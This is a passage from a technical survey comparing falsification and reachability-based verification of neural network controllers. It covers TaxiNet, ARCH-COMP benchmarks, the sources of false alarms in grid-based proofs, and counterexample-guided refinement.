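| Steering law | Rudder command 0.015·d + 0.008·θ | Steering angle −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂ |
| Starting states | One state near the centreline for tree search; up to 5 m and 20° for deep Q-learning | Every cell up to 11 m and 30° for safety; up to 10 m and 10° for convergence |
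| Stretch of runway | Runs of up to 200 m | Images from a clean 200 m stretch |
| Outcome | Failure at δ = 0.028, none found at 0.027 | Certified and inconclusive cells; convergence in 16 s |

The starting state does not explain the different outcomes. The published failing run began 0.74 metres from the centreline and almost parallel to it, well inside the starting set of the convergence proof. The two steering laws also weight offset and heading error similarly. One metre of offset changes the steering command as much as 1.7 degrees of heading error in the verified law and 1.9 degrees in the stress-tested one. However, the stress-tested law sets the rudder in a full flight simulator, while the verified law sets a wheel angle that takes effect at once.

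The images are the most likely explanation. The proof covers any run in which the verifier allows, at every step, a steering angle with the same effect as the disturbed command, and the aircraft moves as the two equations predict. Such a run cannot leave the runway from a certified cell, so at least one of these conditions did not hold in the failing run. The disturbances in that run were as harmful as position errors of up to 30 metres, and the generated images may never cause errors that large.

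The difference in size between the image sets supports this explanation. For a fixed position, two latent variables produce at most a two-dimensional surface of images within a 128-dimensional space. Pixel noise fills a small box that extends in all 128 dimensions. Almost every image in that box lies off the surface, including nearly all those Marabou could choose.

### What each method could not have found

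In the stress test, tree search started from a single state, so it did not test an aircraft that begins near the edge. Its disturbances were limited to small changes in brightness. Julian and colleagues left larger changes to a few pixels, such as those from a large skid mark or a reflective puddle, for future work. The search could exploit a gap between dashes when the aircraft reached one, but it could not place dashes or gaps where they would do the most harm.

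Verification covered every starting cell and every permitted sequence of latent values, but it could not have found failures caused by pixel noise that the generator does not produce, or failures outside the clean stretch. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) describes a failure of the second kind on the same runway, with undisturbed X-Plane images. A network for full-size colour images mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. Random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once. A generator trained without images of such markings cannot be expected to produce one, so a proof based on it would not cover the failure.

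Results from other studies of TaxiNet may not fit either column of the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), for example, sorts the network's estimates into five classes of offset and three of heading, and counts an aircraft as failed if its offset exceeds 8 metres or its heading exceeds 35 degrees.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the images from the stress test lie within the generator's range. A simple test would take each disturbed image in the failing run, fix the recorded offset and heading, and search the two latent variables for the closest generated image. An exact match is very unlikely, for the reason just given, so the distance alone would be weak evidence. A better test would compare the steering. For each of the 21 steps, the verifier can compute the full range of estimates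 that the generator can induce at that position, and the test would check whether the disturbed estimate falls inside it.

A second experiment could separate the effects of the images and the dynamics. Katz and colleagues' repository already contains a program that moves the aircraft with the two simple equations but feeds the controller X-Plane images. Adding Marabou's pixel changes to that program would keep the verified dynamics and steering law and change only the images. If the aircraft still left the runway from a certified cell, the images alone would be enough to explain the failure. If it stayed on the runway, the simplified motion or the different steering law would account for at least part of the gap.

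## Benchmark reinforcement-learning policies that both kinds of tool have analysed

ARCH-COMP, the yearly verification competition, has a category for neural network control systems (AINNCS) and a separate one for falsification. In 2026 the two categories shared no benchmarks or tools. The AINNCS results still allow a comparison, because most of the category's reachability tools run their own simulations before attempting a proof.

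Only a few of the AINNCS controllers are known to be reinforcement-learning policies. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for two of the 12 problems, docking a spacecraft and steering a robot around an obstacle. Most of the other networks learned by imitating an existing controller. The verifiers treat both kinds of network the same way.

### Verdicts in the neural network category

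CORA starts with random simulations. If a run violates the property, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis to rule out numerical error. If no run does, it attempts a proof. CROWN-Reach also samples runs to look for failures. JuliaReach picks a single starting point and encloses the run from it in small sets, which makes the simulation rigorous.

Some problems have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 instances in total. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach between them proved 14 and refuted seven, and two remain open. The table shows a selection, with a dash where the competition report gives no network size.

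| Benchmark | State variables | Network layers | Verdict | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | Proved | JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9, CORA 3.2 |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 instances) | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 of 20, in each of nine networks | 3 proved, 5 refuted | Under 0.4 for every tool |
| Airplane | 12 | – | Refuted | JuliaReach 1.9, CROWN-Reach 6.1, CORA 6.8 |
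| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | Refuted | JuliaReach 0.4, CROWN-Reach 1.2, CORA 5.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | Proved | CROWN-Reach 67, JuliaReach 825; CORA inconclusive |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Proved | CROWN-Reach 135, CORA 412; JuliaReach failed |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Proved | CORA 2.3, JuliaReach 7.6, CROWN-Reach 22 |
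| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | Open | CORA gave up after 95, JuliaReach after 7.5 |

The names of the double pendulum controllers are misleading because the two have different requirements. The "more robust" one must keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one is allowed the wider range of −1.7 to 2.

### Where the property is false

The failures were easy to find. Every refutation took less than seven seconds, and those in vertical collision avoidance took about 0.2 seconds or less. JuliaReach found failures for the airplane and the double pendulum by setting every uncertain starting variable to its highest value.

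The airplane must stay within one unit of its original line for two seconds. At the starting point used in the JuliaReach analysis, the equations of motion give a sideways speed of about 1.27 units per second. The controller therefore has less than 0.8 seconds to stop the drift, and the run fails within 0.7 seconds.

In vertical collision avoidance, some of the failures have nothing to do with the network. An aircraft descends towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, and the difference in altitude must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second checks. The strongest climb that any advisory allows is an acceleration of g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, then even with this climb from the first moment, its height above the intruder after two seconds is

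129 − 2 · 25.5 + ½ · 10.7 · 2² ≈ 99.5 feet.

Any weaker response brings it even closer. At the faster descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, the height is 93.5 feet. Four of the five refuted instances use one of these two rates, so no controller could have passed them. The fifth uses a rate of 22.5 feet per second and fails only when the pilot always picks the least helpful acceleration the advisory permits.

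The proofs for this benchmark are also narrower than the stated property, which should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose. They cover only a pilot who always takes the middle option or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A pilot could mix the two, and the resulting altitudes could lead to different advisories later in the encounter.

A reachability tool without a falsifier would usually give an inconclusive result for a false property. It can refute the property only if the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, because then every run from the starting region fails. This is more likely when the starting region is small. In the 2025 competition report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the tool NNV refuted the airplane property in 36 seconds by computing reachable sets from a smaller region.

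These seven instances are a weak test of search because none resembles the ACAS Xu encounters with changing vertical separation, where only about one random run in 21 million failed.

### Where the property is true or still open

Proof times vary much more than refutation times. For the double pendulum instance, which simulation alone could not have settled, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 225 boxes and JuliaReach into 72, while CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer.

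The cruise control property is easy to prove because it leaves a wide margin. The lead car starts at least 79 metres ahead and brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, a following car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind when the test ends after five seconds, and the required gap at that speed is about 52 metres. The proof is therefore weak evidence of how well the network reacts to a braking car.

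The two navigation networks show that training can affect how hard a controller is to verify, even when both controllers are safe. One was trained by standard reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single ones, to make it more robust. Both avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every permitted start, so a search for failures would find none in either. But CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard network as the robust one, and could do so only by splitting the starting set repeatedly. JuliaReach verified only the robust network, as did NNV in 2025.

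Spacecraft docking is one of the two open instances. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance r from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · r,

in metres and metres per second, for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on this nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set is probably part of the problem too. Each coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. At the nearest corner, r is 99 metres and the limit is 0.403 metres per second, while the highest starting speed is 0.396. An over-approximation that adds even 0.008 to the speed there will cross the limit. When JuliaReach halved the range of velocities, the highest starting speed fell to less than half the limit, and the proof succeeded.

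Random simulation also covers this critical region poorly. If critical starts are those with both coordinates in the lowest tenth of their range and both velocity components in the lowest or highest tenth of theirs, only one uniform sample in 2,500 would qualify. A guided search could target these states directly, and a failure there would settle the question.

The other open instance is the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. Between 8 and 10 seconds into the run, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation speed must all be within 0.001 of zero. The network issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 commands, and the error can grow at each one. CORA proved the property in 227 seconds after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width. Because there are four state variables, this leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, of the original starting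 volume. CROWN-Reach could not reach a verdict on the full starting set.

A small change to the system can also make a true property false. In the single pendulum problem, the controller must bring the pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does so when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which models the command as updating continuously, found a simulation that misses the deadline. All four results can be right, because they concern two different closed loops. On the attitude control problem, the 2026 report's table of results lists a refutation by immrax, but its text describes a proof.

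### Neural controllers in the falsification category

Most systems in the falsification category have conventional controllers, but two have neural ones. One network makes a floating magnet follow a changing reference height. The other regulates a steam condenser and is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next.

The magnet may stray from the reference by 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the reference value. If it goes outside this band, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside for one second. A second version loosens the 3 per cent to 4. Khandait and colleagues report these results for ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations, with inputs that change only at fixed times:

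| Search method | 3 per cent: trials with a failure | Mean runs to failure | 4 per cent: trials with a failure | Mean runs to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 | 277 | 4 | 358 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 127 | 5 | 809 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 158 | 10 | 170 |

The means leave out unsuccessful trials, so they overstate random sampling's performance on the looser requirement. If its six unsuccessful trials used all their allotted runs, random sampling found four failures in about 10,400 runs, or one in 2,600. ForeSee, which uses tree search to choose which part of a requirement to try to violate, did about as well, with one in 2,300. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate inputs, needed only 170 runs on average. Its advantage over random sampling was less than twofold on the stricter requirement and about fifteenfold on the looser one, where failures were rarer.

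No tool found a failure of the steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. A proof could settle whether any permitted input causes a failure, but the AINNCS category does not include this system, and the controllers in that category are all feedforward networks without memory.

### Why few tools enter both categories

A falsifier needs a program it can run, while a reachability tool needs the equations behind the program. The falsification category supplies models in Simulink, a graphical simulation environment, and states its requirements in temporal logic. The AINNCS category supplies equations of motion as plain code and networks in a standard exchange format, but describes the properties in a text file. Sasaki and colleagues would like a common machine-readable format for the whole problem. Anyone moving a system from one category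 to the other has to translate it and check that its behaviour stays the same.

The problems also differ in what varies. In most AINNCS problems, it is only the starting state, which determines the rest of the run. Falsification problems mostly fix the start and let an input signal, such as a driver's throttle, change throughout the run. In one benchmark with a chain of five cars, the throttle and brake can each take 20 successive values over 100 seconds, so a search must choose 40 numbers. A reachability tool would have to cover every combination, and the set of states it computes could grow each time the input changes.

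Network size affects verifiers much more than falsifiers. Some AINNCS problems remain unsolved even though their networks are small. A falsifier only has to run the network, so a larger network slows each simulation but does not require a different method.

The scoring gives verification and falsification teams little reason to enter each other's evaluations. AINNCS tools run on the same server, and the results list each verdict with its running time. Falsification teams use their own machines and report how many trials succeeded and how many simulations each took. Under falsification scoring, a tool that proved a requirement true would get zero successes out of ten, the same as a search that missed a failure.

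Simulation counts also leave out other work. ATheNA's developers studied each model in advance and wrote search hints by hand, and GLLMPro's count omits the language model's computing time. Khandait and colleagues plan to accept models in Python, which would remove one obstacle for tools that don't work with Simulink.

### Paired results on reinforcement-learning policies

Few studies run both a search and a closed-loop proof on the same reinforcement-learning policy and report both outcomes, partly because most verifiers for such policies check single decisions. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' table of verification methods cover behaviour over several steps. Much of the evidence from applying both methods to the same neural controller therefore comes from other systems, such as ACAS Xu and the emergency braking system.

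In one of the rare examples, Kresse and colleagues trained controllers on three tasks, including a car-following task and a version of spacecraft docking, then simulated them and analysed their reachable sets. Their networks consist of small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. Each network rounds its input to a grid and gives one fixed command per grid cell, so the verifier can read off the command without bounding the network's output. Bak and Tran gained the same advantage by adding a rounding step to ACAS Xu.

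The two methods gave different results on the third task, Car2D, which uses the same equations of motion as the competition's navigation problem. In 1,000 simulated runs, the controller never entered an unsafe state, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues then changed the commands in 39 grid cells, which took 42 seconds including the analysis, and the altered controller passed verification.

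It is unclear whether the original controller could fail. The 1,000 simulated runs almost never visited several of the regions that Kresse and colleagues changed, so they are weak evidence about what happens there. But Kresse and colleagues describe their reachability calculations as fairly coarse, so the possible violation could be a false alarm. It is only three steps from the start, so a directed search near the flagged states would need only very short runs. A failing run would show that the simulations had missed a real failure.

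On the docking task, simulation exposed unsafe behaviour. Kresse and colleagues took the controller with the most unsafe steps, changed 3,309 grid cells (less than 0.001 per cent of the total), and then certified it as safe until the spacecraft docks. This does not settle the competition's docking problem, which uses a different network.

Results on the car-following task can be checked against a known answer, because simple physics gives the distances and speeds from which braking can still prevent a collision. Kresse and colleagues started the analysis from about 96 per cent of the states in which the car is closing in and can still stop. They repaired and certified all five controllers from that starting set, with no time limit. They also tried STLGym, which continues training with rewards for meeting a safety requirement, on conventional networks for the same task. After 200,000 more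 training steps, all of these controllers still failed in some simulated runs, so simulation was enough to show they were unsafe, without reachability analysis.

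## Where false alarms come from

Cai and colleagues identify two sources of the extra states that cause false alarms in grid-based proofs. One-step error arises within a control period, when the verifier treats the state and the command as independent and encloses the result in a box. Multi-step error arises between periods, when the verifier rounds that box out to whole cells. They measured the effect of both errors on TaxiNet and the braking system, using the grid method of Katz and colleagues as the baseline.

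### One-step error

Suppose a vehicle is x metres off its line, with x between −1 and 1, and the controller commands a correction of u = −0.5x at each step. The next offset is x + u = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the command first computes that u also lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then adds the ranges of x and u, it gets an offset between −1.5 and 1.5. An offset of 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but at x = 1 the controller commands −0.5. If the verifier repeats this calculation for five steps, its range grows to ±7.6, while the true range shrinks to ±0.03.

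*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the dependency problem, in which a method loses precision because it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that the calculation in effect treats the controller as an adversary that can issue any command in its range, regardless of the state. The analysis then misses the controller's stabilising effect.

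Katz and colleagues' bound for TaxiNet has this weakness. Its upper limit for the next heading error combines the largest heading error in the cell with the largest steering angle, although the controller steers back harder as the heading error grows. A rough calculation shows the cost. A cell is 0.172 metres by 0.469 degrees, and the controller holds each steering angle for one second, which changes the heading by about the same angle. With perfect estimates, the next heading error is

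θ + φ = θ − 0.74·p − 0.44·θ = 0.56·θ − 0.74·p.

Over one cell, this expression varies by 0.39 degrees. Adding the separate ranges of θ and φ gives 0.80 degrees, about twice as much.

Even exact limits for each variable only define a box, and the true set of states rarely fills it. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the analysis then turns that box by 45 degrees and draws a new upright box around it, the width grows by √2 again. After eight turns, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the real square has not changed size. Manganaris and colleagues report that this "wrapping effect" made errors compound rapidly when researchers directly combined existing analyses of networks with existing analyses of physical systems.

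Loose bounds on the network widen the box further. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared several ways of bounding the networks in four camera-based systems, including a braking system of their own. There, the range of possible safety margins averaged 1.96 wide with interval bound propagation and 0.205 with star sets. Interval bound propagation was much faster, taking 0.13 seconds per starting box, while star sets took 149 seconds.

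### Multi-step error

Rounding can cause a false alarm even if every one-step calculation is exact. One cell of the braking grid covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car in this cell moves at most 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.015 metres, so its distance from the obstacle is at least 59.385 metres. The car can therefore move at most 1.5 centimetres into the neighbouring cell, but the verifier adds that whole cell, down to 58.8 metres.

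The next step starts from the full new cell, which includes a car at 58.8 metres and 0.3 metres per second. That car crosses into the following cell, so the computed set moves one cell closer to the obstacle at every step. After 99 steps, or 4.95 seconds, the set includes the cell beside the obstacle, and the proof fails.

Even at a constant 0.3 metres per second, the real car would have moved less than 1.5 metres in that time. It would actually have stopped within three steps and about 3 centimetres, because its deceleration is at least 2.53 metres per second squared even when the controller commands no braking.

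The false alarm occurs only when the verifier rounds both distance and speed. Rounding the distance can add almost 0.6 metres per step, or almost 12 metres per second at 20 steps a second, which is about 40 times the highest speed in the cell. If the verifier rounded only the distance, though, the car would stop after crossing at most three cell boundaries. Rounding the speed keeps the car moving. One step without braking cuts the top speed from 0.3 to 0.17 metres per second, but the verifier restores it to 0.3 by keeping the whole cell. Rounding only the speed would let the car cover at most 3.6 metres in the full 238 steps.

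Each move in the chain is possible on its own. A car at 59.41 metres and 0.3 metres per second does cross into the next cell, but it arrives at the far edge of that cell, and only a car at the near edge can make the next crossing. Multi-step error combines moves from different cars into a run that no single car makes. One-step error, by contrast, can add moves that are impossible from any state in the cell.

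An engineer can't delete crossings just because they look absurd. Without a proof that the removed behaviour cannot occur, the result is no longer guaranteed to cover every real run. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists such pruning among the typical mistakes of inexperienced model-builders.

### Composition and unrolling

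Composition reduces one-step error by analysing the dynamics and the network together. In the first example, the verifier would bound 0.5x directly instead of adding the ranges of x and −0.5x. Cai and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The simpler method adds the dynamics to the network as an extra layer. It worked for the braking system, whose dynamics are linear. It failed for TaxiNet because the verifier's first, loose bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent has no finite limit.

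The TaxiNet analysis used exact star sets from the tool nnenum, which record how each command depends on the state. It replaced the sine and tangent with straight-line approximations and added an interval to cover the approximation error. This method gives tighter sets than boxes, but it needs a ReLU network of moderate size. The braking network was too large and used activation functions other than ReLU.

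Jafarpour and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less computation. They combine linear bounds on the network with bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics, which captures the main part of the interaction between state and command. They applied it to a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

Unrolling means analyzing several steps symbolically at once. It reduces multi-step error because the verifier rounds only the final result to cells. In the braking example, the second step starts from the states that the first step can produce, with their reduced speeds, rather than from a full cell. The verifier must still check the intermediate steps, or it could miss a collision that happens before the next rounding.

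The taxiing system shows what each remedy contributes:

| | Baseline | Composition | Composition and two-step unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells after one step from a single cell | 18 | 13 | – |
| Cells after two steps from a single cell | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells at convergence | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set converges | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The convergence figures use the same starting set as Katz and colleagues' proof. The baseline's final set is 175 per cent larger than the two-step set. Cai and colleagues also call this a 175 per cent reduction, which is impossible; the reduction is 64 per cent.

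On the standard TaxiNet problem, all three methods prove convergence, so the tighter sets don't change the result. In two harder versions, a tighter method succeeds where the baseline fails, which shows that the failure was a false alarm. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, the baseline and composition alone both failed to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because the computed sets left it after 3 seconds. Two-step unrolling proved it safe. With a less thoroughly trained controller, which converges more slowly, the baseline failed at 15 seconds and both improved methods succeeded.

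Unrolling can greatly increase computing time. For TaxiNet, the total rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 hours with two, and Cai and colleagues did not attempt three.

Other tools therefore mix short and long calculations. *OVERT* (2021) describes a method that can compute nine quick one-step sets and then a tighter set for step 10, calculated all the way from step 1. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compute a box at each step by default and use the multi-step calculation only where a safety check fails.

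How much unrolling helps also depends on the rest of the procedure. In *Stochastic World Models*, unrolling settled only three cells of the braking grid, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why. One possible reason is that their ordinary forward analysis does not round its sets to the grid after each step, so it already avoids the error in the worked example.

### The control-frequency experiment

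If rounding causes most of the false alarms, a controller that acts less often should be easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. Cai and colleagues tested this by slowing the braking controller from 20 commands a second to 10 and then 5. With three-step unrolling, the share of inconclusive cells fell from 38.7 per cent to 7.4 per cent and then 3.5 per cent.

Their results for different frequencies and numbers of unrolled steps fit together closely when arranged by the time between roundings:

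| Time between roundings | Frequency | Steps unrolled | Cells certified, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

Halving the frequency and doubling the number of unrolled steps have almost the same effect on the count of certified cells. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the 20 Hz and 5 Hz results, as the counts in the main text show.) Changing the networks also made little difference. At 10 Hz, a much larger controller and image generator with attention layers gave 390, 2,890 and 5,707 certified cells for one, two and three steps, almost the same as the convolutional versions. Both comparisons suggest that the rounding is the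 main source of the inconclusive cells.

The lowest row of the grid helps explain the first few results. A car in that row moves at up to 0.3 metres per second, and it must lose all of that speed before the next rounding, or the verifier gives it back. If t is the time between roundings and u the braking command, this requires

t · (2.53 + 5.40·u) ≥ 0.3.

At 0.05 seconds, the controller has to brake with at least 64 per cent of full force. At 0.10 seconds, 9 per cent is enough, and at 0.15 seconds the car stops without braking. Cars that start faster must pass through this row as they slow down, so a failure there can spread to the rest of the grid. With one step at 20 Hz (0.05 seconds), the method certified no cells, not even those where the obstacle was distant and the car was barely moving.

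The slower controllers were easier to verify but slightly less safe. Simulation found failures in 3,463 cells at the original 20 Hz, 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz, increases of 1.7 and 4.4 per cent over the original. A controller that acts less often reacts later, so some cars that could have stopped do not.

The number of certified cells therefore depends on both the safety of the controller and the precision of the analysis. At 20 Hz, at most 6,537 cells could be safe, and the three-step method certified 41 per cent of them. At 5 Hz, at most 6,383 could be safe, and it certified 95 per cent. Ranking the controllers by certified cells would put the one with the most known failures first.

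Some engineers might still reasonably choose the slower controller, because at 5 Hz the car has 3,366 more cells with a guarantee and only 154 more with known failures. They would have to run the controller at 5 Hz in the car, because the proof does not cover the same network at 20 Hz.

### What simulation can show about the gap

Every simulated state is reachable, so simulated runs lie inside the true reachable set, which lies inside the set the verifier computes. The verifier's overestimate can therefore be no larger than the gap between the simulated states and the computed set. Katz and colleagues illustrate this for one TaxiNet cell by plotting the box given by their bound and, inside it, the next positions reached from 300 random starting states.

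Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to the braking system. They simulate from each cell to find the range of cells that the next states fall into. Then they use the verifier to try to prove that no state leaves that range, widening it one cell at a time until the proof succeeds. If the first attempt succeeds, the range is exact to within a cell. If it takes several attempts, the extra cells may be due to loose bounds or to real states that the simulations missed.

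In the worked example, a small sample can easily miss a real state. With uniformly random starts, only one car in 80 crosses into the next cell in a single step, because it must begin within 1.5 centimetres of the edge. A sample of 100 starts therefore has a 28 per cent chance of including no crossings. Peper and colleagues describe a way to build the list of successor cells from samples, but it gives only a statistical guarantee.

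Whole runs are even harder to cover. If 5,000 random simulations from an inconclusive cell all end safely, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under random sampling is below about 0.06 per cent. But the image generator draws four latent variables at every step, up to 952 numbers in a run of 238 steps. A failure that requires the distance estimate to be wrong in the same direction many times in a row could be far rarer than 0.06 per cent, and the proof has to rule it out too.

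Simulation can still suggest why a cell is inconclusive. Geng and colleagues distinguish mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe starting states, from loose cells, where all the states have the same outcome but the bounds are too wide to prove it. No analysis can certify a mixed cell as a whole. A loose cell whose states are all safe is a false alarm.

To guess whether a cell is mixed or loose, they run 1,000 simulations across the starting set and fit a statistical model that predicts the safety margin from the starting state. They treat the cell as mixed if the predicted margin changes sign within it, and as loose otherwise. The guess affects only what the verifier tries next, so a wrong guess can waste computing time but cannot produce a false certificate.

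Akinwande and colleagues later used a more precise analysis to resolve the 3,868 inconclusive cells for the braking system at 20 Hz. All but one were false alarms, and the remaining cell contained a failure that Cai and colleagues' 5,000 simulations had missed.

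## Refining a proof with counterexamples

When a proof fails, the verifier can try again with smaller cells or tighter bounds. Doing this everywhere wastes most of the effort on regions that did not cause the failure. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method from software verification, uses each failed proof to identify where the next attempt needs more precision.

### The loop

The method repeats four steps:

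1. The verifier analyses the system. It either proves safety, which ends the loop, or finds a possible path to the unsafe set.
2. From that path, it extracts a candidate run, meaning a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. A simulator replays the candidate on the original system. If the run fails, the controller is unsafe and the loop ends.
4. If the run is safe, the verifier refines the abstraction at the point where it departed from the real system, then returns to step 1.

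Bak and Tran's procedure for ACAS Xu follows this pattern, but it refines the whole grid at once.

A safe replay clears only one run. In a grid proof the alarm is a chain of cells, and a different state in the first cell might still follow the chain to a failure. Peper and colleagues give a test for the whole chain. If R₀, R₁, …, R_M are the cells and f is one step of the closed loop, let

S₀ = R₀ and Sₖ = Rₖ ∩ f(Sₖ₋₁).

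Sₖ contains the states in the k-th cell that a real run can reach by following the chain. If any Sₖ is empty, no run follows the chain, so the counterexample is spurious. This remains true even if the verifier can only over-approximate f. But if an over-approximated Sₖ is not empty, a concrete run is still needed to prove a failure.

In the braking system's false alarm, for example, a slow car appears to cross a whole cell at every step. After one step, a car that has crossed into the second cell is still at least 59.385 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.174 metres per second. It travels less than a centimetre in the next step, so it cannot reach the third cell, which begins at 58.8 metres, and S₂ is therefore empty.

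The remedy is to split the second cell, separating the narrow strip that the car can reach from the rest. Splitting the third cell, where the set becomes empty, as Peper and colleagues describe, would not help, because the second cell would still lead to one of the two pieces. Even after the second cell is split, a longer spurious chain remains, from the strip to the rest of that cell and then onwards. The loop therefore needs a few more rounds, until the bound on the speed reaches zero.

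Practical tools limit the number of rounds. *S³* (2026) applies the loop to a reinforcement-learning policy for MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. The loop splits cells along the spurious chain until the chain disappears or the loop reaches its limit on splits. If it reaches the limit first, the result is inconclusive.

A spurious run is less useful if the tool only deletes it. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a tool that searches for failures on a neural network that imitates the system. The tool replays each failure in the real simulator, removes the inputs that led to spurious failures from the permitted set, and searches again. Removing a single input leaves all the nearby ones in the set, and the network is probably wrong about those in the same way.

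### What the verifier can split

A verifier can split the starting cell, a neuron's input range, or the range of a state variable at a later step. Splitting the starting cell narrows every range computed from it, and splitting an unstable neuron removes the slack in that neuron's bounds. Splitting a state variable's range at a later step tightens the bounds on the dynamics at that step, such as the straight lines that bound a sine. The proof succeeds only if every piece passes, and it remains sound because every run of the original system falls in at least one piece.

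CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues describe in *Closing the Loop*, can make all three kinds of split and divides the chosen range near the middle. If the split is partway through a run, CLIPPER recomputes the later sets separately for each piece, because an enclosure built for one piece doesn't cover runs that pass through the other. Splitting later states as well as the starting set took 15 to 25 per cent longer for the same number of pieces, but gave the tighter final sets described earlier. CLIPPER looks for a counterexample each time a bound fails, but only to stop early if the system is unsafe. It chooses splits using gradients alone.

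The choice of splits matters because the number of pieces, like the number of grid cells, can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of n variables into K parts gives Kⁿ pieces, and choosing the splits well avoids many of them.

### How a spurious run chooses the split

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use spurious counterexamples to choose which neuron to split. They verify single image classifiers, with no closed loop. Linear bound propagation gives a lower bound w·x + b on the safety margin. Over a box of inputs, this bound is smallest at a corner determined by the signs of w. If the bound is negative at that corner, they run the real network there. An unsafe output ends the search. A safe output means the counterexample is spurious, because the bound was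 too loose at that point.

They then look for the neurons whose relaxations caused the error. In their example, two neurons have equal influence on the output. The input to neuron A ranges from −2 to 18, and the input to neuron B from −4 to 4. A rule based on the width of the range would split A. At the spurious counterexample, however, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The upper bound on A's output there is

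18 · (8 + 2)/20 = 9,

which is 1 more than the true output of 8. The corresponding bound for B is 4 · (0 + 4)/8 = 2, while its true output is 0. B contributes twice as much error, so it is the better neuron to split. The full score multiplies this gap by the neuron's weight in the linear bound. It ignores errors in the lower bounds, because the verifier can already reduce those by adjusting their slopes.

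The new rule reduced the mean number of branches on a deep network to 8, from 1,699 with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the average benefit of each split. On a wide network, it raised the mean from 33,533 to 52,884 but lowered the median from 5 to 4, so a few hard cases account for the increase.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the counterexample helps by measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead. The deep network needed 11 branches on average rather than 8, so most of the improvement on that network came from other parts of the score. The counterexample mattered more on the wide network, where using the centre raised the average to 79,847 branches.

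The same construction could work for a closed loop. CLIPPER's multi-step bounds are linear in the starting state and the disturbances, so the corner where the bounds are worst would give a starting state and all the disturbances needed to replay a candidate run.

### Refining only where a set meets an obstacle

Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, choose where to refine without extracting a run. A loose set matters only if it overlaps the unsafe set, so their method, CARV, computes quick one-step boxes until one overlaps an obstacle, then recomputes that box symbolically from an earlier step. It looks back a limited number of steps for a set it has already refined. If that is not enough, it rebuilds the sequence from the start in longer symbolic jumps.

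They tested CARV on a simulated ground robot that must pass two round obstacles in 52 steps:

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting set into 6 × 6 × 18 pieces | Proved | 540 seconds |
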